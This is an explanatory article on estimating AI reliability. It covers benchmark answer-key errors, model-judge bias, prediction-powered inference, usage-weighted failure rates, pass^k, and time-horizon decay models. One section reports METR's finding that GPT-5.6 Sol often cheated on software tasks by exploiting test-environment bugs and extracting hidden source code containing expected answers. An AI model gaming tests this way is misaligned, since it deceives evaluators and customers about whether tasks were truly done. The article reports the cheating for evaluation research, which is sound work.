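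*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of models' apparent failure rate comes from errors in the benchmarks. The researchers took fifteen popular benchmarks, many of which developers had set aside because the best models scored around 95% and the remaining errors looked like noise. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. In a sample of 300 simple arithmetic problems from the benchmark SVAMP, they removed 27 questions and corrected the answers to three more, which reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks that allowed this comparison, benchmark errors caused at least three quarters of the models' apparent errors.

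The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. It did so on 20% of problems of this type whose answer was a prime number. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but errors in an answer key could hide systematic faults in other models too. The cleaning cannot find an error in the key if every model gives the same wrong answer.

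Benchmarks for agents have similar problems. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly on these clean tasks, and so did calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed success. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that if the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident it solved a task looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which is unsurprising because a wrong key can cause the same correct solution to be marked wrong on every run.

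OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, covered the 138 tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the tasks most likely to have problems, so that share does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks would still be flawed.

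### Model judges

Many tasks have no answer key, and evaluators increasingly use a language model to mark the answers. Zhao lists three known biases of such judges: they may favour an answer for its position, its greater length, or its resemblance to their own output. Using several judges does not solve the problem, since they may share a bias and give the same wrong verdict.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The task was to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. A judge's accuracy on comparisons where users preferred Claude, plus its accuracy on the rest, would total 2 for a perfect judge and 1 for random guessing. The totals ranged from 1.14 to 1.46. For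 three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, nominal 90% intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts missed Claude's true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

Preferences are hard to judge because often neither answer is objectively better. Lee and colleagues' correction did not beat human marking alone with any of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, because none was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

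### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, combines many machine-marked answers with a small set that people have also marked. It does not need separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. With the judge from the first example, it works as follows:

1. The judge marks 100,000 answers and flags 4,740 of them, or 4.74%.
2. People mark another 1,000 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 20 failures.
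3. The judge marks the same 1,000 answers and flags 47, made up of 18 real failures and 29 good answers. It has therefore overcounted by 27 in 1,000, or 2.7 points.
4. Subtracting the overcount from the judge's rate gives 4.74% − 2.7%, or about 2.0%.

The judge's average bias appears in both the 4.74% and the 2.7%, so the subtraction removes it, however bad the judge is. What remains is sampling error from the two sets of answers, and the standard error includes both:

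SE = √( w(1 − w)/n + V/h )

Here n is the number of machine-marked answers, h is the number that people also marked, and V is the variance of the difference between the judge's mark and the human mark. In the example, the first set contributes 0.07 points and the second 0.55, so the 95% interval is about 2.0% plus or minus 1.1 points.

The interval is valid if the human marks are correct, the human-marked answers are a random sample, and the sample is large enough for the normal approximation. The sample may be too small when failures are rare. If the judge and the people happen to agree on every answer in a small sample, V is zero, and the interval wrongly treats the judge as perfect.

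A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets. It starts from the failure rate in the human-marked set and adds λ times the difference between the judge's flag rate in the large set and in the human-marked set. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.37. The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give these margins for the example:

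| Method | 95% margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction from the two error rates | ±1.25 |
| PPI | ±1.09 |
| Human marks alone | ±0.87 |
| PPI++ | ±0.71 |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the judge's marks. PPI++ does better, getting about the precision of 1,500 human marks from only 1,000. This gain is useful but modest, given that it takes 100,000 machine-marked answers.

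Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples with yes-or-no marks, no other standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. In their Chatbot Arena test, PPI++'s 90% intervals had close to the right coverage for all six combinations, using human votes on only a tenth of the comparisons. But the intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while the ordinary formula would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The method corrected for the judges' bias, but adding their marks did not narrow the intervals.

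### Reusing a correction

Human marking is expensive, so evaluators are tempted to reuse old human marks for a new system. Lee and colleagues show that this can bias PPI. Suppose the 1,000 human-marked answers came from an older version that failed 20% of the time. The judge would flag 20.4% of that version's answers, an overcount of 0.4 points. Subtracting this from the 4.74% flagged for the new version gives 4.3%, when the true rate is 2%. The formula based on the two error rates would still give 2% because c and a have not changed, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

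That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The correction's denominator, c − a, was 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw marks placed it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, because dividing by a small c − a magnified the error.

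PPI++ with separate human marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true difference. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between them when there was almost none. Two subjects are too few to show how common such failures are, but they are enough to make separate human marks for each system the safer choice. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's error rates, with intervals, for every system compared.

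All these corrections assume that the human marks are correct, which is only approximately true. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their relabelled questions with another team's expert review and found one where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. An error rate of 1% hardly matters when a system fails 30% of the time, but it matters when the failure rate is also 1%.

### When the definition decides the result

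Sometimes people agree on what a system did but disagree about whether it counts as a failure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

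| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard method contains neither of the other two estimates because it covers only sampling error under one definition of failure, not the choice of definition. The gap is so large partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Rescoring a few attempts can therefore change the estimate substantially. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

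The standard method, which counts detected cheating as failure, is the most appropriate of the three for a reliability claim. A customer who orders working software has not received it if the program passes only because the model found the hidden tests. Leaving the cheating attempts out measures how well the model does when it does not cheat, and it removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The standard method may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It may also overstate the model's reliability, because any cheating that METR did not detect counts as success.

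## Weighting test results by actual use

Even with a perfect oracle, a test gives the wrong failure probability if its mix of demands differs from the mix in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while a second who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and would reject the system. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a representative German sample is 90.7%, which meets the promise.

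An assessor avoids this problem by building the operational profile into the estimate:

1. Divide the demands into categories, such as questions about balances and questions about disputes.
2. Estimate from usage logs the share P_k of demands that fall into each category k.
3. Run n_k tests within each category and record the failure rate q_k.
4. Add up the failure rates, each multiplied by its category's share: p̂ = Σ P_k · q_k.

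If the shares are known exactly, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ P_k² · q_k(1 − q_k) / n_k )

The best way to divide the tests depends on who will use the result. The help desk system's failure probability was 1.3% at the first branch and 6.25% at the second, where more questions concerned disputes and deceased customers. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 1,000 tests.

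| Tests on balances, disputes, deceased customers | SE at first branch | SE at second branch |
|---|---|---|
| 900, 90, 10 (the first branch's mix) | 0.33 | 1.81 |
| 721, 223, 56 (smallest error at first branch) | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 333, 333, 334 (equal) | 0.37 | 0.58 |

A test that copies the first branch's mix of questions includes only ten about deceased customers, yet such questions account for 64% of the failures at the second branch. A test with equal numbers of questions in each category estimates the failure rate almost as well at the first branch and much better at the second. A supplier with many buyers should therefore test every category well and publish the failure rate for each, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

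The categories also have to be fine enough that the mix of demands inside each one has little effect on its failure rate. Wiesbrock therefore proposes dividing them until all demands within a category are about equally likely to fail. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, and recommends dividing them as finely as is practical. However, finer categories each contain fewer tests and logged demands.

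### One model, several failure probabilities

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how much the weights can matter for a language model. They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. It answered 90.9% correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The expected accuracy under three mixes is:

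| Share of BoolQ and RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 48% and 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 10% and 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's failure probability rises from 13% to 41% when only the mix of questions changes. Sonnet's changes much less because its scores on the two datasets are close together. The mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question. The middle mix matches the relative sizes of the two datasets.

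GPT-4o's score of 55.2% looks doubtful because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions. The low score may partly reflect how the test was run or scored. The weighting arithmetic is correct either way, but the example is weak evidence about GPT-4o's reading ability.

### HIP-LLM

These results come from experiments with HIP-LLM (HIP stands for hierarchical imprecise probability), a method that includes usage weights in a Bayesian estimate. It divides a model's use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It uses the weights to combine subdomain success rates into a rate for each domain, and then domain rates into a rate for the whole model.

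The method treats domains as independent, so results in coding do not affect the estimate for reasoning. Subdomains of the same domain share a typical success rate μ and a strength ν, which sets how closely they cluster around μ. If μ and ν were known, the estimate for a subdomain with C correct answers in N tests would be

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The shared information counts as ν imaginary tests with success rate μ. HIP-LLM infers μ and ν from the results of all subdomains in the domain, so the estimate for a subdomain with few tests also draws on results from the others, as in HiBayES. An assessor who doubts that two domains are independent can make them subdomains of a single larger domain.

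HIP-LLM differs from HiBayES in its explicit usage weights and in its priors. The priors for μ and ν have four parameters, and the assessor gives a range for each parameter instead of a single value. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations of values within these ranges. For every possible success rate, it then reports the lowest and highest posterior probability that the true rate is below that value. The band between the two probabilities is called an envelope.

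As a simplified example, suppose the assessor believes that μ is between 80% and 90% and that ν is between 30 and 100. If the model answers 6 of 10 questions correctly, the formula gives estimates from 75% to 87%. With 600 correct answers out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 60.6% and 62.7%. Using a set of priors protects against a bad choice only if the set includes some reasonable ones. If the true rate is 60%, every prior in this set was too optimistic, and even the lowest estimate from the small test is 15 percentage points too high.

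Turning a belief into parameter ranges is also harder than it looks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate the belief that μ lies between 80% and 90% into ranges of 8 to 18 for parameter a and 2 to 4 for parameter b. The prior mean is a/(a + b), which is 80% when a = 8 and b = 2, and 90% when a = 18 and b = 2. But the method lets the parameters vary separately, so it also allows a = 8 and b = 4, which gives a mean of only 67%. The resulting set is wider than the stated belief, though this is at least a cautious error.

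### What the experiments support

The main experiments covered four models and four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reading. Dataset sizes served as weights, which gave coding 15% of the use and reasoning 85%. The paper acknowledges that these weights are a stand-in for real usage data. Changing the prior for μ mostly moved the envelope, while changing the prior for ν mostly changed its width. The definition of success mattered little in the one case tested. Counting a coding task as passed if any of three attempts worked raised Sonnet's success rate from 47.1% to 49.4%.

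Some of the paper's reported results are inconsistent. Applying its weights to its table of accuracies gives GPT-4o an overall success rate of 68%, but the paper's forecasts start at rates between 80% and 87% for all four models.

A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods. Each method used, in turn, the true usage weights, weights with errors of up to 20%, and weights taken from dataset sizes. With 1,900 tests, the true weights gave smaller errors than the dataset weights, but with 19,000 tests they gave larger errors for every method. The wrong weights changed the other methods' estimates by only about 0.2 percentage points in the larger test, so the simulation is a weak test of how much wrong weights matter. Two of HIP-LLM's ranges for the median also lie entirely outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.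 The simulation therefore adds little to the arithmetic argument for usage weights.

The researchers also ran 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session to examine HIP-LLM's assumption that every task starts afresh. The stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and the envelopes moved smoothly. This shows how the result responds to a different success rate, but not what happens when one failure makes the next more likely.

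### How precise are the weights?

The weights are also uncertain, because a usage log is a sample. Suppose four of the help desk's 400 logged questions concern deceased customers. Their observed share is 1%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.3% to 2.5%. If the other two categories keep their ratio of ten to one, p ranges from 1.0% to 1.9% across this interval. Narrowing that range requires a longer log rather than more tests. If 400 of 40,000 logged questions concerned deceased customers, the interval for their share would be 0.9% to 1.1%.

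For a log of L independent demands, the uncertainty in the weights adds a second term to the squared standard error:

SE² ≈ Σ P_k² · q_k(1 − q_k) / n_k + (1/L) · ( Σ P_k · q_k² − p² )

The expression in the last bracket is the variance of the failure rate across logged demands. It is zero if all categories fail equally often, in which case errors in the weights don't make the estimate less accurate. For the help desk, estimating the weights from a log of 400 demands raises the standard error from 0.33 to 0.39 points when the tests follow the first branch's mix.

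An assessor who wants a cautious estimate can calculate a confidence interval for each category's share of use, then put as much weight as the intervals allow on the categories that fail most. With three categories, each interval needs 98.3% confidence for all three to contain the true shares at least 95% of the time. The intervals give the range of plausible profiles that Zhao recommends. HIP-LLM can also accept a probability distribution for the weights, although its theorems treat them as fixed.

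### Many wordings of one demand

Two users can ask for the same thing with different wording or formatting, and a language model may answer one correctly and fail the other. In 2024, as Zhao recounts, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model dates from 2023, so the figure is not evidence about current models. It is also the gap between the best and worst formats, and does not measure how often users write prompts in the worse formats.

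Zhao proposes estimating success over the wordings that people really use. Write K(x|d) for the share of users with demand d who express it as x. The failure probability is then

p = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x|d) · q(x)

where the first sum runs over demands and the second over the wordings of each demand. Suppose 70% of customers use a standard wording on which the system fails 1% of the time, 25% use a looser one with 4% failures, and 5% write in fragments with 30% failures. The failure probability for this demand is 0.7% + 1.0% + 1.5%, or 3.2%. A test with only the standard wording would give 1%, and an unweighted average over the three would give 11.7%. Measures of sensitivity to rewording, such as the prompt-robustness metric that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, therefore cannot replace data on how people write.

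Data on how users word the same request could come from their own edits, from different messages that express that request, or from asking people to phrase it themselves. Someone must also check that each variant keeps the original meaning, since a model's similarity scores do not establish this. If the test consists of randomly sampled user messages, it already includes variation in wording, and a separate allowance would count it twice.

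### Modelling the operating conditions

For a train that must detect obstacles on the track, the categories are combinations of weather, light, track and signals, and there are far too many to count in a log. In September 2026, Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, proposed building the profile from simpler parts. An engineer lists the relevant conditions and divides each into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Public statistics provide the frequency of each class on its own.

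The engineer then describes how the conditions depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as the rule that it never snows in warm weather. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 70% of the time. If the engineer treated the two as independent, 3.5% of the tests would have snow in warm weather. With the rule, all the snowy tests have cold weather, and the overall frequencies of snow and warmth stay the same.

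Other dependencies are looser, such as the one between temperature and time of day. The engineer draws a typical curve of temperature over the day, and an algorithm finds the joint distribution that stays closest to it while preserving the known frequencies of temperatures and times. A noise setting controls how strictly the temperature follows the curve. The result is a Bayesian network, a model of how each condition's probabilities depend on other conditions, from which testers can sample representative cases.

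The separate frequencies of conditions do not determine how often they coincide. Suppose there is fog 10% of the time and low sun 20% of the time, and the detector fails exactly when both occur. If the two are independent, its failure probability p is 2%, but the same frequencies allow anything from 0% to 10%. The estimate therefore depends on how the engineer describes the dependency, and that description needs to be checked against real observations. Wiesbrock suggests correlation tests for this, and reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did better than choosing combinations without regard to their frequency.

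With the model, testers can also reuse older test results. The second tester of the dog and cat system can weight the results for the 900 dogs and 100 cats by their real frequencies and get an expected accuracy of 90.7%. This estimate is only about as precise as one from 450 representative photographs, because it relies heavily on the 100 cats. Even representative testing takes many cases when the requirement is strict. If a system fails 0.05% of the time and the limit is 0.1%, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests to keep the probability of each kind of wrong decision at 5%. He therefore suggests combining the method with simulation, which requires evidence that simulated failures match real ones.

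### When the log is private, incomplete or out of date

All these methods need data that outsiders rarely have. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no operational records for their models. They cite a 2025 study of ChatGPT use as the most comprehensive data of this kind, but the habits of all ChatGPT users are a poor guide to those of one billing desk's customers. A company that runs its own service has better access to usage data, although privacy rules may limit what it can keep, and important groups of users may be too small to measure. The system's own failures can also skew the logs, because customers who got bad answers about one subject may have stopped asking about it.

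Profiles also become outdated as usage changes. If questions about deceased customers rise from 1% to 3% of the help desk's work, p rises from 1.3% to 2.1%. The company can keep its test results for each category and update only the weights, and it may be able to estimate the new weights from unlabelled questions. Zhao recommends dating each profile and checking whether it predicts later failures.

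Reweighting cannot account for demands outside every tested category, because there are no test results for them. If a share u of future use falls outside the tested categories, and the system fails on a share p_in of the rest, then p lies between (1 − u) · p_in and (1 − u) · p_in + u. With a p_in of 1.3% and a u of 2%, the range is 1.3% to 3.3%, so the system might exceed a failure limit of 2.5% even though it meets that limit across the tested categories.

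The company can roughly estimate u from the log. Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next demand belongs to a category never seen before is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of logged demands. If a log of 400 demands has eight such categories, the estimate of u is about 2%. The rule depends on future users resembling past ones, so it fails when the company opens the service to a new group. The company can then collect a new log through a limited launch, or have the system refer unfamiliar requests to a person, which helps only when the system recognises them as unfamiliar. Without such a safeguard or evidence about the untested demands, an assessor can support a failure limit of 0.1% only if the tested categories cover more than 99.9% of use.

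## How failures add up over repeated runs, long tasks and several models

If each demand is an independent draw from actual use, the failure probability p determines R(N), the chance of N demands without failure. But people also run the same task again, hand over one task that takes hours, or ask several models and take the majority answer. The chance of failure then also depends on whether failures fall on the same tasks or are spread over all of them.

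### Repeating the same task

Two measures describe k independent attempts at one task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed. Programmers have long used pass@k for code generation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a success on the third try comes too late. If q is the probability of failing a given task, and E stands for the average over tasks, then

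pass@k = 1 − E[q^k]

pass^k = E[(1 − q)^k]

Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time on average even if one always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish such agents.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 5 runs of a task (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
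| 5 successes in 5 runs of a task (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Success on 5 fresh tasks, R(5) | 33% | 33% |

The last row is the same for both agents because either one has a 20% chance of failing each fresh task. In general, R(N) is 0.8^N for both.

A help desk with a different customer on every call needs R(N), so it has no reason to prefer either agent. A firm that runs the same report every night needs pass^k, and should choose the first agent if a single trial shows that it can produce the report. A programmer who can use tests to identify a correct solution can keep retrying, so pass@k applies and the second agent is better. The programmer still pays for the failed attempts, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends counting those attempts and the effort of reviewing them in the cost per success.

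To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes c. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages over tasks. Both estimates are right on average if every attempt starts from the same state. For example, if one attempt cancels an order, the evaluator must restore it before the next attempt.

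For a single task, however, the estimate is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents with simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success rate on this task is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 17%. Eight users will also usually bring eight different tasks, and ten runs of one task provide very little evidence about the others.

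### How unevenly failures are spread

Pass^k is never lower than (1 − p)^k, and for k above 1 the two are equal only if all tasks are equally hard. For two runs the gap is exactly the variance of q between tasks:

pass^2 = (1 − p)² + Var(q)

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes comparing pass^k with the k-th power of the success rate as a quick check on whether repeated runs share hidden conditions, such as task difficulty. In the original τ-bench results, now of historical interest, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%, well above the 1.9% it would have had if all the tasks had been equally hard.

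Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A program checked the company's final records, including for changes the agent should not have made. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. That is far above the 0.03% expected if all the tasks were equally hard, although the paper calls it a steep drop. Opus 5 is therefore much closer to the first agent than to the second, and over 70% of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded in 51.7% of runs, is closer to the second agent, with a pass@20 of 89% and a pass^20 of 11%.

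The 47.5% applies to a company that picks one of these tasks at random and runs it 20 times. If 20 customers each bring a different task, Opus 5 has a 0.03% chance of completing all 20 tasks correctly.

Long software tasks show the same pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. These tasks are close to the model's 50% time horizon. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, across METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs were independent. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours can therefore solve some two-hour tasks every time and others never.

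### A constant failure rate

The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of it. Write S(t) for the probability of succeeding at a task of length t, and λ for the failure rate per minute. In a further short stretch dt, the agent fails with probability λ · dt, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − λ · dt)

The solution is exponential decay, as with a radioactive substance:

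S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln 2 / λ

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a model for METR's results in which an agent has a constant rate of failure over the length of a task. Task length is the time a person would need, regardless of how long the agent takes. The half-life h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One possible reason for the constant rate is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

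The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon, h, determines the horizon for every other success rate. The horizon for a success rate s is h × ln s / ln 0.5, which is 0.32h for 80%, 0.15h for 90% and 0.0145h for 99%.

Ord tested the first of these ratios on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

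Claude Opus 4.5's results depart much further from the half-life model. METR measured its time horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Under the model, a half-life of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure.

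### Why the half-life model misses

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how METR measures them. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, and a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve flatter. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

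Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and this noise also tends to lower the 80% horizon. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had only estimates.

Variation in task difficulty would produce a gap even if the measurements were perfect. Suppose that an agent never fails on half of all tasks, and that on the other half it fails at a constant rate with a half-life of 37 minutes. Its average success rate is 80% on 27-minute tasks and just over 50% on 289-minute tasks, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The average failure rate per minute declines with task length, even though the rate within each task is constant, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the half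 that the agent never fails. The example is too simple, since this agent's success rate would never fall below 50%, however long the tasks were. Ord raised the possibility of such an effect in a footnote to the original paper.

Recovery from errors is another possible explanation. A long task gives an agent time to notice and repair its mistakes, so the failure rate per minute may really fall. Hamilton (2026) tested for a falling rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data:

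S(t) = e^(−(t/b)^κ)

Here b sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. According to the blog post, agents do better as a task goes on, and people are better still at correcting errors.

This persuaded Ord that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But the new curve does not fully explain Opus 4.5's results. With κ = 0.6, the model's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and matching the measured 27 minutes requires a κ of about 0.48. Ord had expected a lower, more human-like κ for this model, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord suggests that the data for a single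 model may be too noisy.

### What repeated runs reveal

A κ below 1 does not show that agents recover from errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same kind of curve. Ruiqi Zhao proves that a METR-style horizon curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information.

Suppose the chance of succeeding at a task is e^(−Z(t/b)^κ), where Z is the task's difficulty. The chance of succeeding twice is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/κ) times as long also doubles it. Averaged over all tasks, therefore,

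pass^2 at length t = success rate of one run at length 2^(1/κ) · t

If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task have the same chance of both succeeding as one run of a two-hour task has of succeeding. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's data. None of the main analyses found statistically significant evidence of a falling rate. Based on pairs of runs from separate batches, the 95% intervals indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models in the newer data that could be tested this way. But when the analysis used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the evidence for a rising rate was not significant for any of ten models.

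The method assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties. It also treats a long task as a short one that continues, although METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. A κ above 1 may therefore mean that errors compound, or only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. We can be more confident in the negative result that the shape of a horizon curve is not evidence that an agent three hours into a task has become less likely to fail.

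Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task can test this more directly. In the 10,664 runs reported in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the success rate fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. Geometric decay, which means a constant failure rate per step, was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a critical length and then collapsed. These results fit the idea that failure rates are roughly constant within one kind of task and seem to fall only when a test mixes several kinds. However, the study compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, neither of which has a falling failure rate, so it could not have detected a falling rate.

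The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. The half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve through its two measured horizons gives about seven seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

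### Majority votes and shared failures

Running several systems side by side and taking the majority answer can prevent many failures. If three systems each fail with probability p, independently of one another, the vote fails when at least two of them do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three systems each fail on 5% of demands, independently of one another, a majority vote among them fails on 0.7%, a sevenfold improvement. Suppose instead that half of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as an outdated document that all three consult. All three then fail together on 2.5% of demands. On the remaining 97.5%, each fails independently with probability 0.025/0.975, or 2.56%, and at least two fail 0.19% of the time. The vote therefore fails on about 2.7% of all demands. Adding two more systems would reduce this only to 2.5%, because the shared cause would affect them too.

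Systems can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that each of the three systems fails on 41% of hard demands and 1% of easy ones, and that a tenth of demands are hard. Each system still fails 5% of the time overall, and on any given demand their failures are independent. But the vote fails on 37% of hard demands, which makes its overall failure rate 3.7%, five times what the simple formula predicts. If each system failed on 60% of hard demands, voting would raise the failure rate on those demands to 65%. Eckhardt and Lee published the theory behind this effect in 1985. The same arithmetic keeps pass^k above (1 − p)^k.

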